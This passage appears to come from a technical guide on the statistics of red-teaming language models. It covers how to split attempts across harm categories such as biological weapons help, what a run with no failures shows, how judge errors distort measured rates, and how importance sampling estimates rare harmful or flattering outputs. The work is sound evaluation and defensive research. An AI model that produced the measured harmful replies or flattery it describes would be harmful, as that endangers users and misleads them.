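$$\tilde S_h^2 = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + (n_h - 1)s_h^2}{Z},$$

where $s_h^2$ is the variance observed so far and $Z$ is a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with $\nu_0 + n_h - 1$ degrees of freedom. The starting guess $s_0^2$ counts as about $\nu_0$ observations, and it keeps the draw above zero even when every attempt has been clean.

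Take the pilot from the worked example again, with $\nu_0 = 2$ and $s_0^2 = 0.25$, one of the settings that Morikawa and colleagues tried. A typical draw is about 0.20 for harassment and 0.05 for self-harm advice. Using usage shares as weights, the gains are

$$\frac{0.50^2 \times 0.20}{10 \times 11} = 0.00045 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.19^2 \times 0.05}{10 \times 11} = 0.000016 ,$$

so harassment would normally get the next attempt. Its gain shrinks as its attempts accumulate. By the time it has had about 50, self-harm advice will typically have the larger gain and get another try, and an unusually high draw can bring that forward.

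Morikawa and colleagues prove that TS-Neyman's split approaches Neyman allocation as the number of attempts grows. They also tested the method with budgets of 100 to 2,000 on two invented populations, each with five groups. In one population, the outcomes were yes-or-no errors, with error rates from 2% to 35%. Compared with Neyman allocation with known variances, squared error was at most 14% higher for TS-Neyman and 36% to 49% higher for an equal split. It was 4 to 38 times as high for the two-stage plug-in rule and 5 to 79 times as high for a plug-in rule that updated after every observation.

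They then used real data from CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They trained a program to classify the comments, sorted the test comments into five equal groups by the program's confidence, and estimated its error rate. The true error rate ranged from 31% in the least confident group to 2% in the most confident. The table shows the squared error as a multiple of the squared error from Neyman allocation with known variances, averaged over 500 runs.

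| Labels | Equal split | Two-stage plug-in | Plug-in, updated every time | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

The figure of 0.90 is presumably luck. The plug-in rules get worse relative to the ideal as the budget grows, because the ideal error keeps shrinking while theirs barely changes. Raising the budget from 100 labels to 2,000 reduced the error of the constantly updated version by only about 6%. At 2,000, that version assigned 1,506 labels to the least confident group, where the ideal number was 703 and TS-Neyman assigned 695.

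Very small pilots explain part of this collapse. When Morikawa and colleagues gave the updated plug-in rule five starting observations per group instead of two, it came within 2% of the ideal on two populations with continuous outcomes. Five observations are nearly always enough to show some variation in a continuous quantity, but five attempts in a category with a 2% failure rate usually produce no failures and therefore show no variation.

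### How much of the gain a pilot can capture

Shen and colleagues ran a larger test with yes-or-no outcomes. They had six language models answer every question in 18 groups 1,024 times each, and used the results as the true success rates. The task was to divide repeated tries among the questions, which stand in for harm categories here. One of the 108 combinations of model and question group had no variation, which left 107.

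With an average of 64 tries per question, dividing them according to the true success rates would have cut the variance by 61% compared with an equal split. The plug-in rule cut it by 8.5%, even though the researchers chose its pilot size with hindsight. The best pilot used more than 50 of the 64 tries. Adding pseudo-counts raised the reduction to 33%, and a version of TS-Neyman adapted to yes-or-no outcomes cut the variance by about the same amount.

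The researchers' own method cut the variance by 34%. It uses the whole pilot to estimate how success rates vary across questions, then interprets each question's result in light of that pattern. For instance, if most questions with a clean pilot are very easy or very hard, the method estimates a low variance for any other question with a clean pilot. Sharing information across questions added only a small gain, so most of the improvement came from not treating a clean pilot as proof of zero variance. With only eight tries per question, the reduction was 13%.

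The method did worse than an equal split in one of the 107 combinations, by up to 2.4%. In that combination, 96 of 100 questions had success rates below 20% or above 80%, and a short pilot could not reliably identify which ones varied most. A short pilot has the same problem with harm categories whose failure rates are near zero.

TS-Neyman also makes it hard to run attempts in parallel, as Shen and colleagues point out, because each choice depends on the previous result. A red team whose experts take a day to grade a weapons transcript would probably prefer a pilot followed by one large round or a few smaller ones.

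### Variance guesses from a smaller model

Another way to avoid wasting expensive attempts on a pilot is to let a cheaper model supply the guesses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a small surrogate model to decide which of a larger model's answers people should grade. The surrogate answers every question 10 times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If the groups contain shares $P_c$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

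$$-\sum_c P_c \log P_c ,$$

which is zero when all 10 answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest go into four equal strata in order of entropy. The number of labels for a stratum with $N_h$ questions is then proportional to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one.

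Even useless guesses from the small model don't bias the estimate, because the method samples at random within each stratum and weights the results by stratum size. Bad guesses can only make the estimate less precise, and the 0.75 limits that loss. The square root is never above 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, which makes the method a cautious adjustment to a proportional split.

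The researchers tested the method on three sets of academic questions and one set of questions about images. They used pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen family and from OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with simple random sampling. The method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average to match the precision of random sampling, ranging from 15% fewer on the image questions to 28% fewer on one academic set. On graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones.

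Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of stratification separately from that of allocation. In one test, stratifying with a proportional split reduced the error to 91.4% of that of random sampling. Allocating by the surrogate's guesses of the standard deviations reduced it to 83.7%, and using the true standard deviations would have reduced it to 82.8%. The guesses therefore achieved most of the possible improvement from changing the allocation, although the simulations are noisy. At 100 labels, the guesses appeared to give a lower error than the true values, which could only happen by chance.

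### Failure rates near zero

All these tests of language models measured accuracy on knowledge, reasoning or coding questions, where wrong answers are common. The lowest group error rate in the TS-Neyman experiments was 2%, 20 times the failure rate for weapons help in the worked example. In the invented yes-or-no population, the group with that rate also made up half of all items, so any sensible method would keep sampling it. Dangerous categories tend to be small and matter because of their severity, but none of the experiments included severity. The worked example suggests that severity weights can make the starting guess more important than the pilot.

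A surrogate may also be of little help in these categories. If the small model refuses nearly every weapons prompt all 10 times, almost all the prompts fall in the zero-entropy stratum, and the method cannot identify which ones might succeed. A prompt that the surrogate complies with all 10 times also has zero entropy. A red team would probably do better to stratify by the surrogate's failure rate than by its consistency, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

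The judge's errors can also distort the estimated variances. The judge described earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, would raise the estimated standard deviation for weapons help from 0.03 to 0.10. Neyman allocation would then give that category about three times as many attempts, which would mainly measure the judge's false alarms. Liu and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers to keep grading errors out of their results.

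A team could test these methods by replaying graded red-team attempts, as Morikawa and colleagues did with online comments. The team would need a great many attempts, because at a failure rate of 0.001, even 100,000 weapons attempts would contain only about 100 failures.

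## What it means to find no failures

A team that makes 211 attempts to get a model's help with biological weapons and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1.4%, not that it is zero. The team can calculate such a limit for any run without failures from the number of attempts alone.

### The upper limit after a clean run

If the failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, $n$ attempts all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is just 5%:

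$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $np$ is close to $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$ and the limit is about $3/n$. This approximation is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

The 95% describes the method. Whatever the true failure rate is, a clean run will produce an upper limit below it at most 5% of the time. A team that starts from a flat prior can also read the 95% as its degree of belief that the rate is below the limit, because the posterior probability is almost exactly 95%.

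| Limit to show | Clean attempts needed | True rate that gives a 90% chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.035% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.0035% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.00035% |

The last column shows a drawback of requiring zero failures. A system needs a true rate about 28 times lower than the limit to pass 90% of the time. The team can instead allow one failure, which raises the limit to about $4.74/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1% then takes about 4,740 attempts instead of 2,995, but a system with a true rate of 0.01% passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. The team has to choose the rule before testing, or it will be tempted to extend the run whenever a failure occurs.

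In the worked example, the split for expected harm assigns 211 attempts to weapons help. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the team finds no failures 81% of the time, and can then claim only that the rate is below about 1.4%, which is 14 times the true rate. Even if the team spent all 1,000 attempts on weapons help and found no failures, it could claim only that the rate is below 0.3%. Public test sets have the same problem. Of the eight that Kaur examined, seven have enough prompts to show a rate below 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to show a rate below 0.1%.

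A clean run is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose a team wants to know whether a failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean attempts multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 attempts multiply the odds by only 1.3.

### Letting the required limits set the split

A developer may care less about the variance of an estimate than about showing that the failure rate in each category is below some limit $u_h$. This takes about $3/u_h$ attempts without a failure in category $h$, whatever the category's standard deviation. Limits of 1% for self-harm advice and 0.5% for weapons help would take 299 and 598 attempts, leaving 103 for harassment and fraud, where the team already knows it will see failures. If the team doesn't have enough attempts to do this for every category, it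 must relax a limit or admit that it cannot show that all of them are met.

The developer can derive the limits from severity. Suppose it will accept an expected harm of at most $K$ per conversation from any one category. Then $W_h v_h u_h = K$, and the number of clean attempts is

$$n_h \approx \frac{3}{u_h} = \frac{3\,W_h v_h}{K},$$

which is proportional to usage share times severity. With 1,000 attempts, weapons help gets 633. It got only 211 under Neyman allocation for expected harm, which also takes the standard deviation into account. With 633 attempts the limit is about 0.47%. The true rate is well within it, yet the run would still contain a failure 47% of the time.

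Expected traffic can also set the limits. If a category will receive $T$ requests a year and the developer will accept $F$ expected failures, the limit is $F/T$, with a smaller $F$ for more severe harms. Suppose the system in the example will handle 10 million conversations a year on the four subjects, 100,000 of them about biological weapons. At the true rate, it would fail on about 100 of these, but the 211 clean attempts rule out only rates that would produce more than about 1,400 failures. To show that the expected number is below one, the team would need about 300,000 clean attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch at a larger scale, with test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries for models that process billions a day. Methods that estimate rare rates with fewer attempts, such as importance sampling, can make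 up part of the difference.

Other industries already set limits by severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Testing alone could not show that an aircraft meets the aviation limit, because the rule of three would require 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure.

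Developers of the most capable AI models more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how often a given harm may happen, so a red team cannot convert them into a number of attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on the criterion of expressing risk tolerance as severity times probability.

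Kaur offers another way to set the number of attempts, based on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the developer initially considers failure rates of $p$ and $p/2$ equally likely. The developer should then release the system only if finding no failures makes the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. That takes 915 attempts without a failure if $p$ is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

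### Determined attackers

All these limits apply only to the distribution from which the team drew its attempts, and a determined attacker doesn't draw from it at random. Even if an attacker did, and each attempt worked 1.4% of the time (the upper limit after 211 attempts with no failures), 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 0.94.

To learn about attackers who adapt, a team can have experts attack the system for a day at a time. Kaur warns against counting every prompt in such a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. If ten campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 26%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 campaigns, all of them failures.

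A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if they would usually succeed against an unsafe system and usually fail against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds that much if an unsafe system failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But if the campaign would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable system, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. To estimate how often a campaign would succeed against an unsafe system, a team can run it against a model that it knows will give dangerous help. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks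 succeed against them.

### False alarms and missed failures

So far we have assumed that the verdicts are correct. The judge described earlier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The next table shows what it would report in each category.

| Category | True failure rate | Share flagged | False alarms among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 20% | 18.8% | 4% |
| Fraud | 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
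| Self-harm advice | 2% | 2.8% | 35% |
| Biological weapons help | 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |

Of every 10,000 weapons attempts, 10 produce a failure. The judge flags 9 of those, but also about 100 of the 9,990 safe replies. As a result, 81% of 211-attempt runs contain no failure, but only about 10% produce no flags. If the team calculated expected harm from the share of attempts flagged in each category, it would get 0.46 instead of 0.34, and weapons help would account for about four-fifths of the increase.

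When failures are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate far more than missed failures do. Missing 10% of failures lowers the measured rate by at most 10%, but the effect of false alarms has no such limit. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate how often Pinterest's users see posts that break its rules. They calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their judge mainly to avoid false alarms, and correct the measured rate once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of it.

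Safety judges can have much higher false-alarm rates. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a check of 500 replies in which a language-model judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. All 43 opened with a clear refusal, then added harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous. With those error rates, a category with a true failure rate of 0.1% would appear to fail about 14% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people found only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged replies harmful. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

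Missed failures matter most when the judge flags nothing. If the judge catches a fraction $t$ of failures, the team has to divide the upper limit by $t$. With $t = 0.9$, the limit after 211 unflagged attempts rises only from 1.4% to 1.6%, but some automated checks miss far more. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, its automated check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. At that detection rate, the limit after 211 unflagged attempts would be 6.3%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while people confirmed 23 defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A language model had written notes about many of the defects, but the check didn't use them. An absence of flags therefore means little until the team has tested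 the judge on real failures.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can undo their effect on average. Solving the earlier formula $m = tp + f(1-p)$ for $p$, where $m$ is the measured rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{t - f} .$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For weapons help, it gives the true rate, $(0.01089 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01) = 0.001$.

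When failures are rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in $f$ can change the result a lot. If the team estimated $f$ at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the true rate. With an estimate of 1.1%, it would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to match similar items in peer reviews, sets the corrected share to zero whenever the measured share is below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%. People would have to read about 50,000 safe replies to estimate $f$ precisely enough for a standard error of 0.05 percentage points in the weapons rate.

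At that point it may be better to ignore the judge and have people grade a random sample. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when correcting the judge's grades gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels alone, assuming that automated grading is free. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of reply helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, was accurate enough to help, although one was on an easier test.

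Choi and colleagues found much the same when models graded each other's answers to academic questions. Only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge and a tested model would have reduced the number of human labels needed, and none would have done so on questions with images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80% of the time. Correcting for Sonnet 5's errors would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

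A better estimator can recover some of the loss. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This lowered squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods and by up to about 30% when they grouped replies by the judge's confidence.

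### Dividing the human checks

The team can also use the judge's verdicts to choose which replies people read. Suppose the judge has graded a very large number of attempts, so the flagged share $m$ is known. If people find that a fraction $a$ of the flagged replies and a fraction $b$ of the unflagged ones are real failures, the failure rate is

$$p = m\,a + (1-m)\,b .$$

This is a stratified estimate with two strata, so Neyman allocation applies. Real failures among the flags make up $tp$ of all replies and false alarms make up $f(1-p)$, so the flagged group's weight times its standard deviation is $\sqrt{tp \cdot f(1-p)} = S\sqrt{tf}$, where $S$ is the category's usual standard deviation. For unflagged replies, the same calculation gives $S\sqrt{(1-t)(1-f)}$. To measure expected harm, the team should therefore divide its human checks in proportion to

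$$W_h v_h S_h\sqrt{t_h f_h} \ \text{ for flagged replies, and } \ W_h v_h S_h\sqrt{(1-t_h)(1-f_h)} \ \text{ for unflagged ones.}$$

With the judge in the example, in every category 23% of the checks go to flagged replies and 77% to unflagged ones. This gives the same precision as grading about six times as many randomly chosen replies.

If the judge is equally good in all four categories, weapons help gets 21% of the checks, the same as its share of the attempts. A random sample of the system's conversations on the four subjects would give it 1%. Its share should be larger if the judge is worse in that category. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that sending more human reviews to the groups where a judge predicts human ratings poorly can reduce the number of reviews by up to 12.9%. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, spread 3,000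 human checks evenly over its harm categories. An even spread is a reasonable way to learn where the judge is weak, but it ignores severity.

The formula for unflagged replies is hard to use when failures are very rare. Only about one unflagged weapons reply in 9,900 is a missed failure, so the team would almost certainly find none in 300 checks. The team could then conclude only, by the rule of three, that the failure rate among unflagged replies is below 1%, ten times the true rate for the whole category.

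The team would do better to test the judge on known failures, such as replies from a model without safeguards. Suppose the judge catches 90 of 100 such replies. The team then makes 10,000 weapons attempts, and people read all 109 or so flagged replies and confirm 9 failures. Dividing 9 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 failures in 10,000, which is the true rate, after about 209 human checks, including the 100 test replies. The estimate is rough because it rests on nine failures. It also assumes that the judge catches the system's own failures as often as those in the test. That may not hold if the test replies are blatant recipes and the real failures are partial answers spread over several turns.

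## Importance sampling for rare failures

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by drawing attempts from a distribution in which the system fails often. The team then weights each failure to correct for how much more often such attempts appear in the sample than in actual use. Within a category such as biological weapons help, this can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, which leaves more of the budget for other categories.

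Plain sampling is expensive because its precision depends on how many failures it produces. By the earlier formula for the relative standard error, reaching 10% at a failure rate of $p$ takes

$$n = \frac{1-p}{0.1^2\,p} \approx \frac{100}{p}$$

attempts. For weapons help in the worked example, where $p = 0.001$, that is 99,900 attempts, about 100 times the whole budget. For a failure with probability one in a billion it is about 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

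### The weighted estimate

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the system under test gives the reply $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if that reply is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) .$$

Now suppose the team draws replies from some other distribution $Q$, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ gives

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x) ,$$

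which is the average of $w(x)h(x)$ over replies drawn from $Q$, where $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$ is the importance weight. The estimate from $n$ replies is therefore

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,h(x_i) .$$

The estimate is unbiased because each term has expected value $\sum_x Q(x)w(x)h(x) = \sum_x P(x)h(x) = p$, and so does their average. This requires only that $Q$ give some probability to every failure the system can produce. If $Q$ gives a failure no probability, the sum leaves it out and the estimate is too low on average.

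The proof holds for bad proposals as well as good ones. What separates them is the variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 h(x)}{Q(x)} - p^2\right) .$$

The best proposal is $Q^*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p$, which produces only failures, in the same proportions as the system does. Every weight then equals $p$, so the variance is zero and a single attempt gives the exact rate. But the formula contains $p$, the rate the team wants to know. Drawing from $Q^*$ would also require knowing which replies are failures, and there are far too many replies to check. Yang and colleagues calculate that even GPT-2, a small model, has about $10^{47}$ possible replies of ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

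### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

Suppose the system fails on a weapons request in only two ways. It gives the instructions directly with probability 0.0002, and it puts them inside a story with probability 0.0008. The table compares two proposal distributions, and the system fails on half the samples from each.

| Reply | Probability under the system | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
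|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
| Direct instructions | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.49999 | 0.0004 |
| Instructions in a story | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 80 |

With the balanced proposal, 1,000 attempts produce about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is $500 \times 0.002/1000 = 0.001$, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% would take 100 attempts, compared with 99,900 for plain sampling.

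The lopsided proposal also produces about 500 failures, but nearly all of them are direct instructions. In 99% of runs the team sees no stories and estimates a failure rate of about 0.0002, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other runs it sees exactly one, which adds $80/1000 = 0.08$ and makes the estimate about 80 times too high. The average over all runs is still 0.001, as the proof shows, but no single run gives an estimate close to that. The variance is 64 times that of plain sampling.

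The team would have no way of noticing this. In the usual lopsided run, which has no story, the results appear to have a relative standard error of 3%, the same as with the balanced proposal. Yang and colleagues use a common check, the effective sample size, which is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ and falls when a few weights dominate. For the failures in that run, it would be at its maximum, because they all have the same weight. They warn that the check can detect uneven weights only among failures that have turned up.

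They also separate the two ways in which a proposal can be bad. If a fraction $r$ of the proposal's replies are failures, the variance is

$$\frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right], \qquad D = \sum_{x}\frac{P_F(x)^2}{Q_F(x)} - 1 ,$$

where $P_F$ and $Q_F$ are the distributions of failures under the system and the proposal. The first term is large when failures are still scarce, and the second when the proposal produces them in the wrong proportions. Both proposals in the table have a first term of 1. The second term is 0 for the balanced proposal and about 64,000 for the lopsided one.

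Long replies make the proportions harder to get right because the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the system's probability for each token were 10% higher than the proposal's, a 100-token reply would have a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

A standard safeguard is to draw some attempts from the system itself. If a random tenth are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance cannot be much more than ten times that of plain sampling. For the lopsided proposal, the variance falls from 64 times that of plain sampling to about seven times. Even with this safeguard, a proposal that misses the main kind of failure is still worse than plain sampling.

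### Rates for 313 harmful queries

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test of importance sampling on harmful replies. They sent 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, to five small or medium-sized models with safety training, without any jailbreaks. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as a failure.

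They first used plain sampling to see how much they would miss by checking only one reply per query. The table shows the percentage of queries that received at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The model produced the single reply by always picking the most likely next token, and the 10,000 replies by random sampling. With few replies per query, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful replies to fewer queries, but the order reversed after about 1,000 replies per query.

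Judge errors could inflate the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would, if its errors were independent, flag at least one reply for 63% of queries whose replies were all safe. But the same judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Angell and colleagues used a version of each model made more prone to harm as the proposal for importance sampling. They chose its settings using 10% of the queries, then used the same proposal for every query. They drew 1,000 replies per query from it and compared the weighted estimates with those from 10,000 replies drawn by plain sampling. The two agreed for most queries, and overall importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They report that 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of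 around 0.0001.

A repeat of the test covered flattery and made-up facts, using two models and 20 innocent but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer trait.

The evidence is much better for rates near 0.001 than for rates below 0.0001. At 0.0001, 10,000 replies from plain sampling contain one failure on average, so the reference rate is very rough. The comparison also left out queries for which plain sampling found no failure, so every remaining query had a reference rate of at least 0.0001, even if its true rate was much lower. Some of the weighted estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to check with any practical amount of plain sampling.

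### Why a query's rate is not a category's rate

Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and measure the randomness in the model's replies. A harm category also contains many different queries, and its failure rate is the average of their rates over some stated distribution. If the team draws $k$ queries at random and takes $m$ replies to each, the variance of the category's estimated rate is

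$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{km} ,$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the rates across queries and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the replies to one query. Importance sampling on replies shrinks only the second term.

If 1% of weapons queries succeed one time in ten and the rest never succeed, the category's failure rate is 0.001, as in the worked example. Even if the team could learn each query's rate exactly, it would need 9,900 queries for a relative error of 10%. With 20 queries, it would have a 0.82 probability of drawing none of the dangerous ones and reporting a rate of zero. If every query instead succeeded one time in 1,000, a single query would be enough.

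Real queries seem closer to the first case. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the queries 25 times each without trying to make them more effective; it refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 rates makes the difference look large, but a team that tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

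To handle variety in the inputs, importance sampling can be applied to them too, drawing dangerous queries more often and giving them smaller weights. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this before most of the work on replies. Its models were tiny and always gave the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often each of a set of target tokens would come next. The true rates, measured with about 4 billion samples, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times.

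The loss used to score the estimates depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth, and is zero when the estimate is right. On the largest model, the two importance-sampling methods were still far from accurate, with average losses of 1.48 and 1.92, but they did better than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values (2.16 and 2.48) and better than guessing the same number every time (2.62).

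Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that when importance sampling is used for the rarest targets, the search over inputs often finds nothing, so the estimate is exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had removed the zeros by adjusting all estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, but this isn't possible when the true rate is unknown. Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which errors matter more. Their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older extrapolation method could do better when underestimates were much worse, because it tended to overestimate. For a category like weapons help, a developer might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

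### Methods that split replies or train a proposal

A team can also avoid building a proposal. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the system itself but pause the replies at several points and shift effort towards those that look as if they may turn harmful. Suppose 100 half-written replies each have a weight of 0.01, and 10 of them look risky. The program copies some of those 10 and drops some of the other 90 until there are 50 of each. The risky replies then have a weight of $0.10/50 = 0.002$ each and the others $0.90/50 = 0.018$, so each group keeps its total weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the completed replies that are failures. It is unbiased even if the program guesses badly which replies will turn harmful.

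Liu and colleagues compared this with the method of Angell and colleagues on StrongREJECT queries to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. The table shows how far the average of five runs was from a reference based on 10,000 plain replies. The last column gives the relative standard error that an average of five plain-sampling runs of that size would have, calculated from the formula for plain sampling.

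| Category | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Plain sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 14% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 16% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 129% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble was closer in all three categories, but neither method clearly beat plain sampling. These failures are too common for special methods to help much, and there were only five runs. In a harder test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. The best version of the weighted ensemble was as accurate there as plain sampling with about twice as many samples. Another version, which scored unfinished stories only by their toxicity so far, did worse than plain sampling.

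The weighted ensemble has a more practical advantage when a developer changes its policy. A proposal tuned to one definition of failure may almost never produce replies that count as failures only under a wider definition. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in the story task and reused the old samples, the estimates from proposal-based methods were eventually about 60% too low, while those from the better weighted ensembles stayed within about 3%.

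For much rarer events, training a proposal can be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to make the event more common while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They tested it on events whose probability they could calculate, such as GPT-2 writing a particular token somewhere in the next 50. For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even including training, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

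At the rates in the worked example, however, training can use more of the budget than it saves. The next table gives results for GPT-2 writing three particular words in a set order within ten tokens, again with 95% of estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples | Samples after training | Saving in computing cost, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
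| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
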